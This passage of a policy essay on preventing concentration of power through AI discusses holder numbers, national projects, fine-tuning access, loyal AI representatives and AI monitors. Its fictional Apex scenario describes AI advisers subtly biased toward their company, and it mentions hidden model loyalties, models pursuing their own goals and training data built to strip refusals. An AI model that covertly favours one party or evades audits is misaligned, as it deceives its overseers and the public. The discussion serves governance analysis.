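| Number of holders | Chance of theft | Chance of a seizure of power | Sum |
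|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | about 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 9 | about 9% | 1% | 10% |

Three holders are the safest choice here. If each had a 4% chance of losing the model, two would be best, and if better security cut that chance to 0.25%, the best number would rise to six. Work on computer security therefore makes theft less likely and also makes it safer to spread power. The calculation leaves out racing, which would favour fewer holders.

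A national project might not end the race, because it would still have foreign rivals. 80,000 Hours adds that a struggle to become the only project could raise the stakes and lead powerful people to take more risks. It says the net effect of concentrated power on other AI risks is unclear.

In a fictional scenario from the same profile, the US government responds to Chinese competition by putting all American AI development under a council of nine. The leading company, Apex, gets only three seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. These favour Apex in ways too subtle for weaker models to detect. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council forecasts economic collapse and the proposal fails, without Apex having to break a law or win a vote. The story is only an illustration, but it shows a weakness in a merged project, since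 nobody outside has an equally good model to check its advice.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, so one group can keep control while another loses it. A national project might keep AI under human control only in the sense that its directors could still reach their goals, even if most citizens no longer could. Anyone who proposes such a project to keep humans in control should therefore specify which humans they mean.

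### Whether spreading power means spreading danger

A commenter in one online debate bet that most measures against concentrated power do more harm than good, because they spread dangerous technology that nobody can adequately defend against. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the weights of a model that can design weapons, but the claim about most measures is probably wrong.

80,000 Hours lists about ten measures, including training AI to follow the law, checking models for secret loyalties, improving security on developers' computers, writing contracts that stop any one party from gaining too much influence, and protecting whistleblowers. At most three spread stronger AI more widely: sharing access to it, building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and giving people AI tools for reasoning and coordination. Some of the others also make an AI takeover harder.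 For example, an audit that finds a model secretly loyal to an executive may also find one that pursues its own goals.

The commenter's objection still matters for funders because measures that don't spread the technology may be too weak alone. An audit can show that a model has no hidden loyalty, but it doesn't help a legislature keep up with a government agency that has far better AI. At some point, other institutions need strong AI of their own.

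### Access without the weights

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. Under supervised fine-tuning access, a developer keeps the weights on its own computers but lets outsiders train their own versions there. For example, a trade union could build an adviser on labour law, and the developer would check the training data and test the result. Supporters hope to get some of the benefits of open weights from models too dangerous to publish.

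One critic objected that closed AI concentrates power through developers' profits and their private use of better models, and that fine-tuning access changes neither. Supporters of fine-tuning access reply that companies which adapt models could take some of the profit and push prices down. They have no similar reply about private use. Releasing new models more often would narrow the gap between what developers use and what the public can use, but it would leave less time for testing. Supervisors could also miss training data designed to remove a model's refusals. And a developer or a government could still cut users off, as happened to Fable's users.

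An *interoperability* rule would reduce dependence on any single developer by requiring all of them to offer fine-tuning in a compatible form. The union could then move its adviser to a competitor if its supplier raised prices or changed its terms. The rule would also make it easier for a criminal whom one developer had turned away to switch to another. Developers could share lists of banned customers, but a shared list would let a few companies, or an official who pressured them, exclude someone from all strong AI at once. The rule would therefore need to include a right of appeal to someone independent of the companies.

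### An AI representative for everyone

Greenblatt's proposal of loyal AI representatives depends on this kind of access, since developers would have to let people train models to serve their own interests. Besides the doubts about equal access and bargaining power, critics raise a problem of timing. As long as AI works best for skilled users, a corporation's lawyers will gain more from it than a worker with little spare time. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, the worker may have no influence left to defend.

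The dilemma is less severe for organisations. Unions, local councils and charities already employ people who could use a strong model well, so giving them early access might protect workers before individual representatives are good enough to do so.

Critics also doubt that the representatives would stay loyal. Somebody would have to train them and pay for computing power for people who couldn't afford it. A government could also impose the reasonable-sounding rule that every representative must obey the law first, then rewrite the law. One reply is that powerful people rarely agree, so some would defend the system while others tried to corrupt it. That is plausible while power is still divided, which is another reason to start early.

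If every representative were completely loyal and pursued only its user's interests, people could find it harder to compromise. A representative that refuses to help its user hurt others is safer, but the user then has to trust whoever decided what it refuses.

### Disclosure and several independent overseers

Regulators could let developers keep their strongest models private but require them to disclose how they use them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says that voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient. She calls for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more visibility into internal use. Disclosure alone would not give outsiders access to the models, and it would reduce commercial secrecy. It could also speed up the race if a company learned from a rival's report that it had fallen behind, so regulators might receive the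 details months before the public.

For models that are too dangerous to release, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing access with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. If they used the model on the developer's computers, there would be no extra copies to steal, but each new user could still leak or misuse the model's output. Barak thinks this access is urgent because legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. He wants the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models as well.

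Barak also proposes AI monitors as overseers. A monitor can read more documents than any human inspector, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so an agency could let it see secret files that no outsider may read. The same technique could protect customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to detect misuse, and Barak would let only AI monitors read such records, with strict limits on what they may report. But someone has to write those limits. A company under inspection could also build a monitor loyal to itself, so Congress would be safer using one from a different developer.

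Adding overseers can also shift power instead of dividing it. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government supervision makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. In June, one administration withdrew a model from the public and also decided which organisations could have it back first. A law could separate these powers by letting the executive suspend a model quickly while a court or an independent board decided who kept access during the suspension. Officials would then gain less from suspending a model without good reason, because they could not reserve it for themselves or their allies.

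The arrangement would be slower, and it would add little protection if every board member owed their job to the president. It would also have to cover internal use. Otherwise the developer's own staff could keep using a model after everyone else had lost access to it, and a suspension meant to reduce danger would widen the company's lead.
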